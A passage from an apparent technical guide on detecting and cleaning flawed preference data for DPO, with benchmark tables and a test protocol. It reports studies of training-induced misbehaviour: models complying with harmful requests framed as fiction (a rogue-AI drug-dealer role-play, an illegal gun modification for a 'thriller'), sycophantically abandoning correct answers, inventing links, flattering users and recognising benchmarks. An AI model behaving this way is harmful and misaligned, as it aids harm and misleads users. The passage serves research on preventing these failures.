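They applied both procedures to Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs, and then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on it with DPO. The first procedure's predictions explained 90 per cent of the variation in how much different features changed. The second's explained 58 per cent, partly because many of its prompt groups contain only about 0.1 per cent of the data (about 260 pairs). Both tests used prompts from Dolci, so they don't show how well the predictions hold for other kinds of prompt.

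The first procedure correctly predicted that DPO would make the model less safe. Models of 7 to 70 billion parameters all refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), the company's own account of this work, traces much of the problem to prompts that use fiction as an excuse for harmful requests. One prompt describes a world without ethics and asks the model to play a rogue AI that has to find a drug dealer. The chosen response plays along and the rejected one refuses. Before DPO, one model refused to explain an illegal gun modification for a supposed thriller, but afterwards it tried to help.

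The models also refused fewer harmless requests after DPO, which is an improvement. Removing every pair that favours compliance over refusal would risk losing it. Bhalla and colleagues therefore compared removing pairs with other ways to intervene, including reward shaping, which subtracts a penalty for the unwanted concept during training:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly the response expresses the concept, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Reversing the sign rewards a concept instead. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can stop a model from learning a behaviour from the data, but it can't push the model further in the opposite direction.

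### Behaviours that were only partly fixed

The second procedure found four more unwanted behaviours:

- flattering users who ask pseudo-profound physics questions
- inventing web links when users ask for help with sensitive topics
- recognising which benchmark a question comes from
- writing crude fan fiction, including a whole cluster in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish

DPO strengthened all four behaviours. The best intervention for each behaviour reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and even those stayed above their level before DPO.

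Removing the pairs that teach a behaviour may not be enough to prevent it, even when those pairs are easy to recognise. Bhalla and colleagues removed the fan fiction pairs by searching for telltale patterns, but DPO still strengthened the behaviour somewhat. They then found a much larger cluster of similar examples in the supervised fine-tuning data from an earlier stage. They think the model could already write such stories, and that other fan fiction in the preference data was enough to reinforce the behaviour.

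Related behaviours also tend to change together. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce only one kind of formatting, such as bold text, most methods reduced emojis, tables and other decoration too. Summing separate concepts assumes that they are independent, and these formatting concepts are not.

Their methods worked better on behaviours they had planted. They rewrote 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples and added pairs for 5 per cent of the DPO prompts to make a model talk about goblins. The model then did so in about half of its answers to benchmark questions, and the interventions greatly reduced this. The interventions also worked on planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence, although removing individual tokens was less effective for these broad traits.

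### When the signal is spread across the dataset

Probe-based attribution failed in a study of sycophancy. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked OLMo 3 models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with replies such as "Are you sure?" The 7-billion-parameter model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time before DPO on Dolci and 32 per cent afterwards. Using Xiao and Aranguri's method to remove as many as 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs hardly changed the result.

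No obvious examples explain the increase in sycophancy. Only 11 pairs involve a user correcting a fact, and none of them rewards giving in. A language-model judge found that chosen responses agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones did (5.9 against 6.4 per cent). When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, that response was chosen in 10.6 per cent of cases. Someone reading the pairs one by one would expect this dataset to make a model less sycophantic.

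The cause seems to be the models that wrote the responses. In nearly half of the pairs, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected response. Under the same challenges, the larger model gave in 13.6 per cent of the time and the smaller one 0.6 per cent. If model $C$ writes every chosen response and model $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

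$$r(y) = \log \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the model would write $y$. DPO therefore teaches the student to resemble $C$ and not $R$ in every respect, including habits that no single pair displays.

Blank and colleagues tested this with 15 pairs of source models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76 per cent of the variation in the students' rates. Model size can't fully explain this result, because in the OLMo 2 family the smaller model is more sycophantic, and students became more sycophantic when it wrote the chosen responses (17.9 per cent) than when the larger model did (11.9 per cent).

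They also trained on random subsets of the pairs written by the two Qwen models.

| Random pairs used for DPO | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

About 75,000 random pairs were enough to match the fully trained model, so it isn't surprising that removing 60,000 from the full dataset had little effect. A different scoring method didn't help either. With OLMo 3's normal settings, a model trained on the 25,000 pairs it rated most sycophantic was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs.

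To limit sycophancy, Blank and colleagues recommend using source models with similar sycophancy rates for the chosen and rejected responses, for instance by letting a judge pick from a large pool. The part of Dolci built this way raised sycophancy to only 21 per cent. Swapping the two Qwen models' roles reduced it to 0.6 per cent, but the student's accuracy on the original questions fell from 58 to 39 per cent, partly because many of its answers no longer followed the required format.

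### When the model already has the behaviour

Rosser and Lee (2026) had similar trouble with supervised fine-tuning data. They trained an OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and picked seven behaviours that appeared to emerge, such as presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal or telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples by several methods, removed the top 10 or 25 per cent and retrained. Except for refusals, this rarely worked better than removing examples at random.

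Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the examples contain both "valid" and a word like "feelings", yet removing the top 10 per cent of examples didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. Deleting all the bold markers from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text.

The scoring methods did have some use. Training on bad advice in one narrow area can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In a separate test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, then, for each method, removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

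| Ranking method | Share of bad advice removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Gradient-based influence | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

But in this test half of the data was bad, and the judge could recognise nearly all of it by reading. Success here is therefore weak evidence that the method would work for a behaviour that no example displays.

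Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the seven behaviours were already present in the model and that fine-tuning only brought them out by making it act as an assistant. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of them. Refusals did not increase with coding data, but appeared once the experimenters added examples that their methods had linked to refusal. This explanation is incomplete, because other tests suggested that the model did learn to validate feelings during fine-tuning, and filtering still failed for that behaviour. The training run was also far smaller than the one behind the published OLMo 3 model.

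### How to tell which case applies

Removing examples can fail to reduce a behaviour even when the signal isn't spread thinly, because many examples may each carry a strong signal and be able to replace one another. For example, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports that models trained on thousands of examples of bad career advice gave harmful answers about 45 per cent of the time. Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed this rate, and removing the most influential fifth reduced it only to 40 per cent. Yet training on a random 5 per cent of the data, about 300 examples, was enough to produce the full effect, whereas the sycophancy in OLMo 3 needed tens of thousands of pairs.

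Two tests are therefore useful, one that removes examples and one that trains on a small random subset. The table gives the expected results. No study has run both tests on all four kinds of case, and the entries for harmful compliance in the second column are inferred.

| Source of the behaviour | Training on a small random subset | Removing top-ranked examples | Likely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minority of the data | Little of the behaviour | Much better than random removal | Harmful compliance in OLMo 2 |
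| Many interchangeable examples | Most of the behaviour | Slightly better than random removal | Bad career advice |
| A faint tendency in most of the data | Little, but more as the subset grows | No better than random removal | Sycophancy in OLMo 3 |
| The model before this stage | Most of the behaviour, even with unrelated data | No better than random removal | Presenting both sides in OLMo 3 |

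Pruning individual pairs makes sense only in the first case. When examples are interchangeable, a developer would have to remove nearly all of them, so it is easier to drop the whole topic or source. For a faint tendency, the developer needs different source models. If the behaviour comes from an earlier stage, the developer needs to change that stage or penalise the behaviour directly during training.

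A ranking can beat random removal without detecting the behaviour. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a trigger word during reinforcement learning and tried to trace it to the training steps that had rewarded it. Ranking the steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the trigger, did over four times better than chance and matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs. When Nautiyal scored individual responses, the same method succeeded in some runs and failed in others, and one apparent success disappeared with a fresh sample of responses from the same model. A developer should therefore include a ranking that ignores the behaviour, such as one by gradient size or response length, and repeat the retraining with several random seeds.

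## How much to remove, what to do with flagged pairs, and how to test the result

With any scoring method, the developer still has to decide where to cut the ranking and what to do with the pairs below the cut. Developers usually delete these pairs, but they can keep the data by flipping the labels, or give the pairs less weight so that they still have some influence. The best choice depends largely on precision, the share of flagged pairs whose labels are wrong.

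### Removing and flipping in a worked example

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, 25 per cent of them wrongly labelled, and a scorer flags 2,500 pairs with a precision of 60 per cent. It finds 1,500 wrong labels, misses the other 1,000 and flags 1,000 correct ones. Removing the flagged pairs leaves 7,500, of which 1,000 (13.3 per cent) are wrong. Flipping the flagged labels keeps all 10,000 pairs and corrects 1,500 labels, but it also makes 1,000 correct labels wrong. Together with the 1,000 the scorer missed, that leaves 2,000 wrong labels (20 per cent).

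Removing flagged pairs leaves cleaner data than flipping their labels, but less of it. We can compare the two options by effective sample size. Random label errors at rate $e$ shrink the signal to $1-2e$ times its size, so a noisy dataset of $N$ pairs is roughly as informative as $N(1-2e)^2$ clean ones.

| Treatment | Pairs left | Share wrong | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10,000 | 25% | 2,500 |
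| Remove 2,500 pairs at random | 7,500 | 25% | 1,875 |
| Remove the flagged pairs | 7,500 | 13.3% | about 4,030 |
| Flip the flagged pairs | 10,000 | 20% | 3,600 |

At a precision of $p$, removal gives an effective size of $833(1+2p)^2$ and flipping gives $10{,}000\,p^2$.

| Precision | Remove | Flip |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (random flags) | 1,875 | 625 |
| 40% | 2,700 | 1,600 |
| 50% | 3,333 | 2,500 |
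| 60% | 4,033 | 3,600 |
| 70% | 4,800 | 4,900 |
| 90% | 6,533 | 8,100 |

Removing flagged pairs beats leaving them unchanged only when the precision of the flags is above about 37 per cent. Flipping their labels helps only above 50 per cent precision, and it beats removal above about 68 per cent.

These figures assume that every label is either right or wrong, so that flipping a wrong one produces a good pair. This assumption fails for near ties and for pairs with two poor responses, so the figures make flipping look better than it is. The formula also treats the remaining errors as random and all pairs as equally informative. If the flagged pairs are rarer or more instructive than the rest, removing them does more harm than the table shows. The effective size measures only how precisely the data determine a preference and doesn't account for how hard the developer then optimises.

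### Where to stop cutting

The same formula gives a rule for a single pair. Let $S$ be the number of right labels minus the number of wrong ones, so that the effective size is $S^2/N$. If a pair's label has a probability $q$ of being wrong, removing it lowers $S$ by $1-2q$ on average and lowers $N$ by 1. For a large dataset in which a share $e$ of labels is wrong, this raises the effective size when

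$$q > \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{e}{2}$$

and flipping the label beats removing the pair when

$$q > \tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{e}{2}$$

If 25 per cent of labels are wrong, a developer should keep pairs whose labels have less than a 37.5 per cent chance of being wrong, remove those between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent, and flip the labels on the rest. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong, the cutoffs are 30 and 70 per cent.

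On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 disagreed with 84 per cent of the labels that the ten reward models scored lowest, 46 per cent of those they scored near zero and 4 per cent of those they scored highest. If GPT-4 was right and about a quarter of all labels were wrong, the rule would flip the lowest-scoring labels, remove the pairs scored near zero and keep the highest-scoring pairs.

A developer can sort the pairs by score, divide them into bands and have people relabel about 200 pairs from each band near the likely cut, instead of picking a round percentage to remove. At the price per label used earlier, three new labels per pair cost about $400 a band.

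Some scorers are too imprecise for removal to help. Luo and colleagues flipped 10 to 30 per cent of the labels in a sample of UltraFeedback, then used a 1.5-billion-parameter model's own implicit margins to find them. This method flagged about 30 per cent of the flipped pairs but also 11 to 13 per cent of the others, so its precision was 24 to 50 per cent. Both flagging rates barely changed with the amount of noise, so precision was lowest on the cleanest data. Removal would do harm with 10 per cent of labels flipped, where precision was 24 per cent and needs to be above 30, but would help with 30 per cent flipped, where precision was 50 per cent and needs to be above 40. True precision is probably somewhat higher, because this test counts UltraFeedback's original errors as false alarms.

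Flagging looked much more accurate in their simulations, where 91 per cent of the flags were right when only clear-cut comparisons had flipped labels. Precision on simulated data is therefore a poor basis for choosing whether to remove or flip flagged pairs in a real dataset.

An experiment on filtering out careless users shows the harm done by poor detection. *Users as Annotators* (2025) trained models by DPO on comparisons of answers from two language models, and compared its filter with an oracle that knew which data to drop.

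| Models that wrote the answers | No filter | Filter | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Careful users are easy to recognise when one answer is usually much better, but hard when both answers come from the same model. In the last row, perfect filtering would have added 8 points to the win rate, but the actual filter added nothing. The best threshold also varied between settings.

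### What the main benchmark found

PrefCleanBench, by Yeh and Li, is the broadest comparison of cleaning methods. It covers 13 methods and four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of responses to harmful prompts. The methods include a GPT-4o judge, the average margin of eight models trained on the dataset, votes by six public reward models, and rules of thumb such as keeping the most complex prompts. Five ways of finding bad pairs have two versions, one that removes the pairs and one that flips their labels.

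For the main results, Yeh and Li fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the chosen responses, then trained it for one pass with DPO at a $\beta$ of 0.1. They measured average gold reward with a reward model that had not been used for the cleaning. They also had GPT-4o compare the model's answers with those of a model trained on the original data.

Removing flagged pairs gave a higher gold reward than flipping their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons. Yeh and Li looked at 50 HelpSteer2 pairs in which most of the reward models scored the rejected response higher. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data, and flipping the labels can't fix that.

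Removing the pairs that a majority of the six reward models rejected was the only one of the 13 methods that raised gold reward on all four datasets. The table compares it with flipping the labels and with the stricter rule that all six models must reject the label.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Majority, remove | Majority, flip | Unanimous, remove | Unanimous, flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.28 | 6.84 |
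| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.05 | 4.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 3.27 | 3.20 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.21 | 5.37 |

On HH-RLHF, flipping beat removal when the vote was unanimous, as expected from the precision argument. The PKU-SafeRLHF results are much harder to explain. Removing the pairs that all six models rejected halved the reward, but removing all the pairs that a majority rejected, which include the unanimous ones, raised it by a third. Models trained on three of the four cleaned versions ended up with rewards near 3.2, so perhaps they all learned the same bad behavior. Repeat runs with other random seeds would help settle this, but the benchmark reports none.

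With a single Llama model, majority-vote removal raised gold reward in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training method. The evidence is weaker across base models. For five models trained by DPO, it raised gold reward in all ten tests on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but in only five of ten on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. A developer with data like the first two has good reason to try it, but it has only about an even chance of helping on data like the other two.

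### Reading the benchmark's scores

Besides gold reward, PrefCleanBench reports a win-tie rate, which counts ties as wins for the cleaned data. Two equally good models that tie in a share $t$ of comparisons have a win-tie rate of $(1+t)/2$. If they tie 30 per cent of the time, the rate is 0.65 with no benefit from cleaning. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods had rates between 0.58 and 0.69, but 10 of them lowered the gold reward. With one of the two alternative gold reward models that Yeh and Li tried, every method scored below the uncleaned data.

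Each win-tie rate is also based on only 200 comparisons, so its standard error is about 3 points. Differences of one or two points between methods are too small to distinguish them, and even a six-point gap could be due to chance.

The choice of cut also makes the comparison between methods unfair. For methods that need a percentage, Yeh and Li tried removing 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent and put the best result in their main table. If all four cuts were equally good and their errors independent, the best would still look about one standard error better than it is. Voting methods have no percentage to tune, so they don't get this advantage.

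The next table shows the gold reward after removing the pairs with the smallest margins.

| Dataset | No cleaning | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 6.14 | 5.93 | 6.33 | 6.06 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.99 | 3.89 | 3.84 | 3.73 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.00 | 6.48 | 5.88 | 5.87 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.66 | 6.53 | 6.40 | 6.54 |

Yeh and Li conclude that the best cut is between 20 and 30 per cent, but the table offers little support for a general rule. On UltraFeedback, every cut lowered the reward, and deeper cuts lowered it more. On HelpSteer2, removing 10 per cent lowered the result by 0.85 points and removing another 10 per cent brought it back to where it started, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the data. If runs vary that much, most of the differences in this table are too small to interpret.

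The benchmark also lacks a run with random removal, so its results can't separate the value of the flags from the effect of training on less data. GPT-4o both cleans the data for two of the methods and judges the answers from all of them. Neither of those two methods performed best, so any bias towards them was evidently small.

### Correcting the loss instead of the data

A developer who knows roughly how many labels are wrong, but not which ones, can change the loss for every pair. Label smoothing does this with the soft labels described earlier, which add a small term for the opposite order. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) subtracts that term instead of adding it. With $\ell$ for the usual DPO loss, $\ell'$ for the loss with the labels swapped and $\varepsilon$ for the flip rate, the corrected loss is

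$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell - \varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If labels flip at random at exactly this rate, the loss averaged over flipped and unflipped labels equals the loss on clean data. The terms for the wrong order cancel, leaving the clean loss multiplied by $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$. In practice nobody knows $\varepsilon$, so the paper suggests tuning it by cross-validation.

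Other methods adjust each pair separately. RW-DPO, the method from Luo and colleagues, gives every pair a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1. If $p$ is the model's probability for the labelled order, the method models the chance of seeing that label as

$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$$

A pair with weight $w = 1$ counts as it would in ordinary DPO. At $w = 1/2$ it has no effect, and at $w = 0$ its label is reversed. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the model clearly ranks the two responses in the opposite order from the label. In the language-model experiments, the method lowered the weights of suspect pairs but did not reverse their labels.

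PLC-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, treats each pair as a mixture of a correct label, a flipped label and a tie. It sets the proportions by comparing the pair's margin with the recent average. The loss combines ordinary DPO, DPO with the labels swapped, and a term that discourages a wide margin in either direction. Because margins are uninformative at first, training starts with ordinary DPO.

Luo and colleagues compared these methods using about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and three random seeds. They measured each method's win rate against a model trained with DPO for as long on the original labels, so 50 per cent means that the method fully made up for the flipped labels.

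| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Noise-corrected loss | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Label smoothing did worse than no correction, even when it used the true flip rate. The noise-corrected loss undid part of the damage from flipped labels. In PrefCleanBench, however, it earned a lower gold reward on every dataset than plain DPO on uncleaned data, even when its own training data had been cleaned by majority vote.

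The results in the last two rows are better than repairing the planted flips can explain. Repair could at best bring a model level with the opponent, yet both methods beat it, even when there were no flips to repair. They may have corrected some of UltraFeedback's own errors, or they may have limited the influence of pairs that would otherwise have affected DPO training too strongly. One measurement supports the second explanation. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance would predict, yet it performed as well as RW-DPO, for which 26 to 51 per cent of corrections fell on flipped pairs, about twice the chance rate.

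Cho and colleagues tested whether it is enough to lower the weights of uncertain pairs without reversing any labels. This version won 53.4 per cent of comparisons with DPO, while the full method won 59.0 per cent. With only the tie component removed, the full method won 57.6 per cent. The results suggest that reversing labels helps, but they come from single runs, and the table covers only the test sets where the pattern was clearest.

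Weighting has a theoretical advantage over deletion in the worked example. If each group of pairs gets a weight proportional to its own $1-2e$, the groups' effective sizes add up. At a precision of 40 per cent, the flagged pairs are worth 100 clean pairs, which raises the total from 2,700 to 2,800. At 50 per cent they are worth nothing. At 60 per cent they are again worth 100, but with a small negative weight, which amounts to flipping their labels and giving them little weight. Deleting the flagged pairs loses almost nothing anywhere in this range, so a more complicated method can help noticeably only when the flags are much more or much less precise.

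### Relabelling with more evidence

Relabelling makes sense when the new label comes from better evidence than the flag did. In the worked example, a scorer that is right 85 per cent of the time would have a precision of 65 per cent, just below the level at which flipping a label beats removing the pair. Requiring three such scorers to agree raises precision to 98 per cent if their errors are independent, but finds only 61 per cent of the wrong labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) used a similar rule to prepare small trusted datasets of 256 and 512 pairs, flipping a label only when three language models all judged it wrong.

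Agreement between annotators is weaker evidence than it appears when there are few votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends filtering out pairs on which fewer than 70 per cent of annotators agree. With four annotators, a three-to-one split passes. If people are evenly divided on a pair, four random annotators will split three to one or agree completely 62.5 per cent of the time, so this rule keeps most true ties.

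*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provides the clearest case for flipping. It trained a reward model on pairs that language-model judges had checked, and used a separate set of human-checked pairs to pick the best version of that model and guide the judges. For a much larger pool of public data, it kept a label without further checks if the current reward model agreed with it. Otherwise, it asked the judges, showing them similar pairs that people had already labelled. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, provided another test. The process kept about 26 million pairs and filtered out 14 million.

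An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the pairs that were kept averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. Adding pairs from the discarded pool with their labels flipped raised the average to 88.6. The second model also had more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flipping, but it does show that discarded pairs can be useful when several sources agree that the labels are backwards. In an earlier test, adding 12 million uncurated pairs had not improved on the initial model.

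### Rewriting the prompt

None of these corrections helps if the prompt itself is the problem. *Instruction Quality Matters* describes a repair procedure:

1. The model to be tuned writes two responses to the prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. If the lower score falls below a threshold, GPT-4o rates the prompt on seven qualities, such as clarity and completeness, and explains its faults.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the prompt using that feedback.
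4. The model writes two new responses, and the cycle repeats up to three times.

With 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, this raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 11.9 to 18.8 per cent after DPO. Filtering by reward instead lowered it to 9.0 per cent. A Mistral model's win rate rose less, from 13.0 to 14.6 per cent.

The same reward model chose which prompts to rewrite and labelled the resulting pairs. When a different reward model labelled them, the Llama model gained less, rising about 2 points from 11.7 to 13.9 per cent. The detailed feedback accounts for only part of the benefit. In a version that rewrote every prompt once, GPT-4o reached 16.2 per cent without the feedback and 19.5 per cent with it.

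Each rewrite costs about $0.0026, so one round over all 32,000 prompts would cost roughly $83. The main risk is that making a prompt clearer may also change what the user meant to ask for. People judged that 88.4 per cent of rewritten prompts kept the original intent. Rewriting too many prompts also hurt results with SimPO, possibly because the responses became less varied.

### Thresholds in a current pipeline

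*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) reports the cut-offs used to filter preference pairs for a recent family of Japanese language models. For each prompt, the fine-tuned model wrote four responses and a 120-billion-parameter open model scored them. The best became the chosen response and the worst the rejected one. A pair then had to pass the following tests.

| Test | Helpfulness pairs (scored 1 to 10) | Safety pairs (scored 1 to 5) |
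|---|---|---|
| Score of the chosen response | Above 6 | Above 3 |
| Gap between the two scores | At least 2 | At least 1 |
| Longer response divided by shorter, in tokens | At most 1.5 | At most 1.5 |

The score requirement rejects pairs like the two wrong answers about boiling water, the gap requirement rejects ties like the two "INFUSE" responses, and the length limit reduces the chance that the model just learns to write longer responses. None of these tests would catch a wrong answer that the judge rates highly.

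The final datasets contained 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Liu and colleagues trained with a $\beta$ of 0.5, which optimises more weakly than the 0.01 used in several of the studies above. They don't report results for other thresholds, so these numbers are only a sensible starting point.

A fixed threshold also removes more of some kinds of data than others. One collection of maths problems supplied 5,000 pairs when the 8-billion-parameter model reasoned briefly but only 874 when it reasoned at length. A model that usually gets the answer right produces few pairs with a wide gap, although a limit on total length may also have excluded some. A developer should count how many pairs each part of the data loses before accepting a threshold.

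### A test protocol

Random selection can be hard to beat. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that picks which of a model's own responses to label during DPO training. The method chose prompts on which the model was uncertain, then response pairs with wide implicit margins. With the same number of labels, it did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. This task differs from pruning a finished dataset, and the largest model had 7 billion parameters, but pruning methods also need to be compared with a random baseline.

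A sound test of pruning would include these steps:

1. **Train on three datasets.** Use the full data, the pruned data and a random subset of the same size. Draw a new random subset for each seed, so that one lucky draw can't decide the result.

2. **Match the training steps.** With batches of 64, one pass over 10,000 pairs takes about 156 steps and one pass over 7,500 takes about 117. Train all three models for 156 steps, and evaluate them at step 117 as well. Keep the learning-rate schedule the same.

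3. **Use several seeds.** In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 points. If it is 1.5, three seeds per dataset can reliably detect only a difference of about 3.4 points, and five seeds can detect about 2.2.

4. **Use enough prompts and count ties as half.** Two equal models then score 50 per cent. With 2,000 prompts the standard error is at most 1.1 points, compared with 3.5 for 200.

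5. **Bring in an evaluator that did not score the training data.** It should come from a different model family where possible, and people should check a sample of its decisions.

6. **Vary the optimisation strength.** For DPO, try values of $\beta$ such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. For a reward model, use best-of-$n$ selection over a wide range of $n$. Plot gold reward against divergence, and compare the datasets at equal divergence as well as at each one's best setting.

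7. **Keep the final test separate.** Choose the cut and $\beta$ on one set of prompts and report results on another.

The choice of evaluator can greatly change the measured size of an effect. Cho and colleagues used the 80 Vicuna questions to compare answers from a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PLC-DPO and with DPO. A reward model preferred the PLC-DPO answers in 76.9 per cent of comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred them in 61.3 per cent. Measured from an even split of 50 per cent, the improvement was less than half as large with Claude as the evaluator.

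Testing with preference scores alone can also miss damage to a model. When Oh and colleagues trained against a weak judge, some models won over 90 per cent of comparisons while their accuracy on standard knowledge and reasoning tests fell by more than 10 points. With one judge, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on randomly chosen pairs lost 9.6 points of accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9, because accuracy collapsed with some seeds and not others. Active selection prevented the collapse and kept accuracy steady, which win rates would not have shown. The protocol therefore needs to include tests with fixed answers and should report results for every seed, not just the average.

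Three datasets, four values of $\beta$ and three seeds make 36 runs. PrefCleanBench's DPO runs each took less than 90 minutes on four H200 GPUs, so all 36 would take about two days on similar hardware. A developer with less computing time should drop some values of $\beta$ before dropping the random subset.

The pattern across the runs then indicates what to change.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
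|---|---|---|
| Pruned and random subsets both beat the full data, but only with fewer steps | Training on the full data ran too long | Stop earlier and keep the data |
| Pruned data beat the random subset but not the full data | The flags are useful, but the cut is too deep | Remove fewer pairs or lower their weights |
| Pruned data win at only one value of $\beta$ | That value happens to suit the pruned data | Compare each dataset at its own best value |
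| The lead over both grows with optimisation strength | Pruning removed errors that optimisation exploits | Keep the cut |
| The lead shrinks or reverses as optimisation gets stronger | Pruning left some kinds of response thinly covered | Find the affected slices and restore their pairs |

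## Keeping rare but valuable examples

Pruning can remove most of a rare slice of a dataset while the average test result stays the same. Suppose 1,000 of a dataset's 100,000 preference pairs belong to such a slice, for example legal questions in Swahili. Their labels are as good as any others, but their scores average one standard deviation lower than those of the ordinary pairs. If scores are normally distributed, a developer who wants to remove the lowest 20 per cent of the ordinary pairs sets the cut-off 0.84 standard deviations below their mean. That is 0.16 standard deviations above the slice's mean, so the cut removes about 56 per cent of the slice. If the slice's scores average two standard deviations lower, the cut removes about 88 per cent.

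| Ordinary pairs removed | Slice removed, scores 0.5 SD lower | 1 SD lower | 2 SD lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 39% | 76% |
| 20% | 37% | 56% | 88% |
| 40% | 60% | 77% | 96% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Several of the selection methods above keep only a tenth of the data, as in the last row. If the rare pairs score one standard deviation lower on average than the rest, these methods would keep about 11 of the 1,000 rare pairs.

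The loss would barely change the overall test score. If 1 per cent of the test prompts come from the slice and accuracy on them falls from 80 to 60 per cent, overall accuracy drops by 0.2 points, well within the random error of a 2,000-prompt test. A small improvement on common topics would cancel the drop.

### Why rare pairs score low

Held-out loss is high for a rare pair because the scoring model has trained on few pairs like it. Selective DPO trains each scoring model on half of the data. If a dataset contains six pairs of some kind, a scoring model trains on about three of them, and if it contains only one, the model that scores that pair has trained on none. The loss can be high whether the label is right or wrong. Implicit margins from a model trained on a small random sample have the same weakness.

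A reward model is less reliable on topics that its training data barely cover. Its margins on those topics may shrink towards zero, which makes a clear pair look like a near tie. A wide spread in margins across several reward models would reveal the problem, but not if they all rely on length or style for those topics.

Influence scores depend on how much of the validation set comes from the slice. Suppose training on one Swahili legal pair lowers the loss on similar pairs by 1 unit and raises it on everything else by 0.02. If the slice makes up 1 per cent of the validation set, the pair's net benefit is

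$$0.01 \times 1 - 0.99 \times 0.02 = -0.0098$$

The pair therefore counts as harmful, even though it helps its own slice fifty times as much as it hurts the others. Its score would turn positive if the slice made up more than about 2 per cent of the validation set. A rule that keeps only mid-range influence scores might keep this pair, since its score is close to zero, but a rule that keeps only the top scores would drop it.

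Agreement scores underweight minority views. Suppose 20 per cent of annotators sincerely prefer the response that the rest reject. With one label per pair, their preference appears in 20 per cent of the labels. With a majority vote among three annotators, it appears in 10 per cent, and with five annotators, in 6 per cent. Extra votes reduce random mistakes, but they also reduce the share of labels that reflect the minority view.

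Ranking preference pairs by how closely they match one unwanted behaviour rarely flags examples on rare topics, because unrelated pairs score near zero. It can still flag rare examples that resemble the behaviour. For example, frank advice to drug users about avoiding an overdose could look much like compliance with a harmful request.

### Why rare examples matter

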